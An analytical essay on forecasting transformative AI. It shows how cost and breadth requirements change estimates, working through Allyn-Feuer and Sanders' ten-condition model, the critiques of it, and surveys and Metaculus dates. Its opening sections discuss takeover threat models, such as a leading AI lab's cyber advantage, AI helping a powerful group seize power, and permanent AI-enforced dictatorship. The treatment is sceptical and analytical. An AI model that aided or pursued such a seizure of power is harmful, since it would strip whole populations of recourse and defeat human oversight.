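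A leader that is several months ahead can keep its advantage for much longer than that, because it keeps improving while others catch up to its earlier abilities. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader that stays 4 to 7 months ahead can reliably complete tasks about two to three times as long as its followers can. Nobody knows whether such a lead would be enough to seize power. It would matter most if the leader could act quickly and stop others from catching up.

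Even a monopoly on a decisive weapon may not lead to domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and it would have needed public support and enormous armies to occupy its rivals. A more ruthless government might have tried, so this is only one piece of evidence.

The spread of these abilities makes it harder for one group to dominate the others, but it also gives more people the means to do serious damage. Once a model's files are public, its developer can't withdraw them or prevent users from removing the safeguards.

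### People, supplies and consent

Hackers might shut down a country's power stations, but they can't occupy its capital. The example system could design a new weapon, but people would have to test it, build it and supply the troops who used it. Whoever took power would then have to collect taxes, keep food in the shops and find people willing to enforce orders. A system that excels only at theory, design and programming can't do these jobs, though broad AI might eventually be able to.

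Kokotajlo's scenarios avoid some of these difficulties because the AI in them works through institutions that already have people and supplies. A state with a strong army might need only a way to disable its rival's communications. A party close to winning an election might need to persuade only a few more voters. A narrow system is therefore much more likely to be enough when it gives a powerful group the one thing that group lacks. An AI that starts with nothing, or a small group without supporters, would have to acquire nearly everything else first.

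This weakens the claim that the system would be sufficient by itself, but doesn't refute it. Every cause depends on other conditions, as steam engines depended on coal mines. The AI's importance depends on whether the transition would have happened without it. If the state would have won the war anyway, the AI was at most a minor cause.

### Grave without being transformative

Seizing power is not always transformative. There have been hundreds of coups and attempted coups since 1950, many of them terrible for the people involved, but none caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Even the Black Death and the two world wars fell short of that by Muehlhauser's measures. A cyberattack that closed hospitals and banks for a month would be a catastrophe, but the world could recover and be much the same afterward.

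A seizure of power using AI could differ from past ones if it covered most of the world and the new rulers could make it permanent. People have usually been able to outlive a dictator, bribe his guards or flee to another country. A world government with automated surveillance and weapons might make all of these impossible. Human extinction would also be a larger change than any past revolution. Someone who calls a costly hacking or weapons system transformative therefore has to explain how the change would spread so far and why nobody could reverse it. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries would probably need machines to do much of the policing and administration, so the argument again depends on broad AI.

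### Misreading dangerous abilities

Readers can easily mistake test scores for real-world power. The claim that Mythos Preview can take over a corporate network is true of a simulation without defenders, but a reader could easily think it applies to any company's network. Similarly, a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 13 per cent of voters would change sides. To predict an election result from that shift, a campaign would have to know how many voters would talk to the AI for 15 minutes, how much the effect would fade before polling day, and what the other side's AI would be telling voters.

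A company can have excellent reasons to restrict a model that receives OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but the rating doesn't measure whether the resulting harm would be permanent or would change how most people live. The rating alone therefore doesn't show that a model is transformative. A system that isn't transformative may still need special precautions, just as governments strictly control nerve agents although nobody expects them to cause another industrial revolution.

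## Seeing how the choice changes a forecast

Forecasts of transformative AI usually give a single date or probability, which makes it hard to see how much the result depends on requiring the AI to be cheap and broad. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give each requirement its own probability, so a reader who thinks a costly system would be enough can remove the cost requirements and recalculate the total.

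### Ten conditions and their product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions for AI to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and estimated the probability of each one given that the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for the AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
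| Its running cost falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay the AI past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
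| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

The combined probability is 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250. Running cost has the lowest probability, so it reduces the total most. Learning speed matters because an AI invented in 2038 would have only about five years before the deadline to learn nearly every human job, and some jobs take slow practice in the real world.

The low total of 0.4 per cent is for cheap AGI by 2043. The authors think costly superhuman AI is likely to come first, and Sanders wrote in the online discussion of the forecast that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than the cheap version. He added that they would have given a higher probability for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled world output. They also set aside one-time catastrophic acts, for which they consider cost irrelevant, so the 0.4 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI causes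 a catastrophe by 2043.

The forecast also depends heavily on the deadline. The authors put the chance of the same cheap, broad AI at 41 per cent by 2100, and Sanders's quick guess for 2053 was 3 per cent.

### Removing the conditions on cost and robots

One commenter argued that the contest's organisers were really interested in existential threats, and that an expensive superhuman AI could pose one. If that is right, the forecast should drop the $25 ceiling and the need for cheap robots, and perhaps the expansion of chip production too. Removing a condition means dividing the total by that condition's probability.

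| Conditions removed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Cheap robots | 0.7% |
| $25 an hour | 2.5% |
| Both of these | 4% |
| Both of these, and more chips and power | 9% |

So the choice of definition alone can raise the forecast more than twentyfold. The calculation is crude, though, because the remaining probabilities are for a world on its way to cheap AI. For example, the authors give only a 38 per cent chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay. This is partly because they expect cheap AI to arrive close to the deadline if it arrives at all, so a war could easily push it past 2043. A costly AI on course for 2033 could be delayed by several years and still meet the deadline. If delays didn't matter at all, the forecast would rise from 9 per cent to 24 per cent.

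In the recalculation, the 60 per cent for algorithms still refers to AI that can learn nearly any human task, so the result is the chance of a costly but very general AI. The example system needs to master only theory, design and programming, so it should be more likely, perhaps much more.

But the 9 per cent is only the chance that a costly AI will exist. To forecast a transformation, we have to multiply it by the chance that such a system would be enough to cause one, which is the point in dispute. If that chance is one in four, the forecast is a little over 2 per cent.

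### Counting costly AI as an accelerator

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a different correction. He kept the contest's definition but objected that the authors had listed extreme events that could delay cheap AI and none that could speed it up. He suggested three:

- an international race to build AGI, like the space race
- a superintelligent but expensive AI that is good enough at science to make key breakthroughs
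- very fast economic growth that pours money into AI

In his model, cheap AI arrives by 2043 either because the world was on track and nothing delayed it, or because the world was not on track and one of these events rescued it. For illustration he gave each event a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and the whole calculation is:

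(0.01 × 0.38) + (0.99 × 0.14) ≈ 0.14

Nearly all of the result comes from the rescues. The costly AI scientist can also stand alone in the same formula.

| Accelerators included | Chance of cheap, broad AI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Costly AI scientist, at 1% | 1.4% |
| Costly AI scientist, at 5% | About 5% |
| All three, at 1% each | About 3% |
| All three, at 5% each | About 14% |

In his reply, Sanders conceded that he and his co-author had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, that it was "very reasonable" to do so, and that doing so leads to much higher numbers. Their list includes a superintelligent but expensive AI only as a possible cause of delay, because it might warn people to slow down.

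The 5 per cent figure still needs support. Ngo himself pointed out that a world that isn't on track may be decades behind, which would make it harder to get back on track than it is to delay a world already on track. His formula also assumes that no war or regulation interferes once an accelerator has worked. If the authors' 38 per cent applied to those cases as well, the result for the costly AI scientist alone would drop from about 5 per cent to about 2. There may also be some double counting, since Sanders said their original estimates already assumed that early AGI would speed up progress and investment.

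One way to judge the figure is to break it into parts. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a costly AI scientist by 2038, and a 10 per cent chance that its discoveries would then lead to cheap algorithms, chips and robots within the five years left. Multiplying the two gives 5 per cent. People who think factories take a long time to build would probably put the second chance below 10 per cent, while those who expect software to improve explosively would put it higher.

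Ngo's result and the commenter's 9 per cent refer to different events, so a person could accept either correction and reject the other. The commenter treats costly AI as sufficient by itself, so that forecast comes true once a general enough machine exists, whatever it costs. Ngo's forecast comes true only when AI can do nearly all human work for $25 an hour, and a costly system counts only to the extent that it helps bring that about.

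### The dispute over multiplying ten conditions

Several critics objected to the method itself as an example of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a plausible probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. People can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including ones that later happen. They may forget that success at the early stages makes the later ones more likely, or overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

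Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection. They admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds" but denied making either error. For instance, they assumed that people would build chip factories and power plants far faster in a world on the way to cheap AGI than they do today. Without that assumption, their 46 per cent would have been much lower.

On this point their mathematics is sound. One commenter claimed that probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent, but the rule

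P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

holds for any two events. The difficulty is in imagining the conditional world properly. Ngo noticed that much of the authors' concern about war involved Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, although a world that had massively expanded chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan. Sanders agreed that they might have stayed too close to today's distribution of production. The correction makes little difference, however. Raising the chance of avoiding a delay from war from 70 to 90 per cent raises the total only from 0.40 to 0.51 per cent.

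Paul Christiano raised a more fundamental objection, that many of the conditions can make up for each other. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. Suppose the cost of AI has to fall a hundredfold, and software and hardware can each cut it by a factor of 1, 10 or 100, with equal chances. If we require at least a tenfold cut from both, the chance of success is 4 in 9. But a hundredfold cut from either one is also enough, so the true chance is 6 in 9. Using conditional probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because their product is the chance that all ten conditions hold, which equals the chance of cheap AGI only if cheap AGI needs all ten.

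Sanders answered that they had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, so the estimate already allowed for very efficient software. That deals with much of the trade-off between software and chips, but less well with robots or learning speed, each of which has its own condition.

Another commenter defended the method, saying that businesses routinely use it to estimate things like how many website visitors will become customers, and asked for more evidence before anyone called it a fallacy. But a business can measure how many visitors pass each stage, and there are no comparable data for attempts to build AGI. The 0.4 per cent estimate is probably too low, even for AI that does nearly all human work at $25 an hour. Listing the conditions separately was still useful because it let the critics find exactly where they disagreed.

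### Comparing the cost assumptions with systems in 2026

The 16 per cent for running cost rests partly on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Sanders explained that they used the brain as a starting point and didn't expect AGI to imitate it. They allowed for early AGI to need anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second.

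An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If one rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁰ operations a second cost $200,000 an hour, and the price has to fall 8,000-fold to reach $25 an hour. For 10²¹ operations a second, it has to fall 80,000-fold. On these assumptions, 16 per cent doesn't look unreasonable.

The AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 suggest that some very difficult work needs far less computing than the authors estimated for the brain. If an hour of each agent's work cost $74, the higher of two rough estimates, the same money would rent only 37 H100s for that hour, which together provide less than a two-thousandth of the authors' lowest estimate. The true cost may have been higher, and the agents couldn't do most human jobs. But if research mathematics needs so little computing, the lower end of the authors' range deserves more weight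 than they gave it.

Christiano made a similar argument in 2023 about self-driving cars, which he thought used about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sanders found this a good argument but wasn't fully persuaded, because the cars drove poorly on unfamiliar roads and in unusual situations. The same objection can be made today, since a system can be cheap at the tasks it has mastered while nobody knows what it would cost to make it as adaptable as a person. Epoch AI's test of models as employees suggested that quality, not price, is still the obstacle for much ordinary work.

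This also affects the total less than one might expect. Sanders said that lowering their estimate of the computing needed by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 per cent. Using the top of that range, 36 per cent, gives a total of 0.9 per cent, still below 1 per cent. Even if the price were certain to fall below $25, the total would be only 2.5 per cent. Anyone who thinks events since 2023 have refuted the forecast therefore has to revise the estimates for other conditions too, such as those for algorithms and learning speed.

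### How the delay between costly and cheap AI matters

The longer a costly AI takes to become cheap, the further apart forecasts based on the two definitions will be. AI Impacts observed that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short delay. It also warned that past applications are a poor guide, because an early human-level AI might cost several orders of magnitude more than a person and be much slower.

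Suppose a forecaster thinks that a costly AI able to do everything people do has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year from 2027 onwards, if it hasn't arrived already. The table shows the chance of having it by the end of each of two years, and the chance of having a version costing no more than a human worker by then, if the price takes two or ten years to fall that far.

| | By 2032 | By 2043 |
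|---|---|---|
| At any cost | 26% | 58% |
| At human cost, two years later | 19% | 54% |
| At human cost, ten years later | 0% | 30% |

A 200-fold gap would take roughly two years to close at the rate Epoch AI measured in 2026, and ten years at Zhu's slower rate. The choice of definition hardly changes the forecast for 2043 if the price falls at the faster rate, but nearly halves it at the slower one. The definition matters most when the deadline is close, because the price may not have time to fall. If the first system is narrow as well as costly, the forecaster also has to add the time it takes to become broad, which may be much longer.

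### Other forecasts with more than one milestone

The gap between one group's date for costly AI and another group's date for cheap AI would reflect both their definitions and their opinions about technology. Comparing dates from the same source is safer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Both questions asked what would be feasible and required machines to be cheaper than people, so neither slow adoption nor cost explains the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of whole jobs and everything that could go wrong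 in them. The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with dates of 2060 and 2164.

If two nearly equivalent questions can produce answers 69 years apart, a forecaster shouldn't read too much into any single date, or assume that people who answered a question with a price in it noticed the price.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weak version has to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general version faces harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot, so the four-year gap reflects differences in difficulty and breadth. Neither date is a forecast of transformative AI, because neither question sets a maximum running cost or requires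 AI to have changed the world.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, divides progress into a series of milestones. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), a superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher some months later, and superintelligence around the end of the year. The order matters more here than the dates, which the group has since revised. The scenario is a version of the route claim in which the route is very short, since AI goes from excelling at a few kinds of work to excelling at everything within a year. But the group's definitions of the programmer and the researcher require them to be cheap enough to run many copies, so a system that a laboratory could afford to run only once or twice would not meet even these early milestones.

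At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Its definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short could delay the date by decades. The example system would not meet this definition, no matter how much it discovered.

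The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median respondent gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both of these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent, half of 80. For that person, the chance that AGI had arrived would pass 50 per cent only after 2050.

### How to write a question that doesn't hide the choice

Someone who wants a forecast of transformative AI can avoid most of these confusions when writing the question.

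1. Decide whether the question is about an ability or an effect. "Will an AI be able to do this?" and "Will this have changed the world?" need separate probabilities, even if the forecaster thinks that one guarantees the other.
2. Ask about the same ability twice, once at any cost and once at or below a stated price, with the same deadline and the same forecasters. The difference between the answers then shows how much the condition on cost matters to them.
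3. Say what the price covers. It should apply to a correct result rather than to an hour of computing, and include failed attempts and human checking. Give the year of the dollars as well.
4. List the tasks and set the standard. AI Impacts asks whether an AI would count if it replaced every hairdresser with slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. It also notes that a few customers might always prefer a human waiter, so a question that says "every job" may never have a positive answer for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
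5. Say how available the system has to be. One copy in a laboratory, a service that only governments can buy and a product for everyone could arrive years apart.
6. Ask for the chance that it never happens, or not before some distant date, so that nobody mistakes a conditional median for an unconditional one.
7. To test the route claim, ask for the chance of cheap, broad AI by 2043 if a costly AI scientist exists by 2035, and again if none does. The gap will overstate how much the scientist helps, because a world that can build one by 2035 is probably making fast progress anyway. A further question can ask how much later cheap AI would arrive if laboratories had the costly system but agreed not to use it for AI research.
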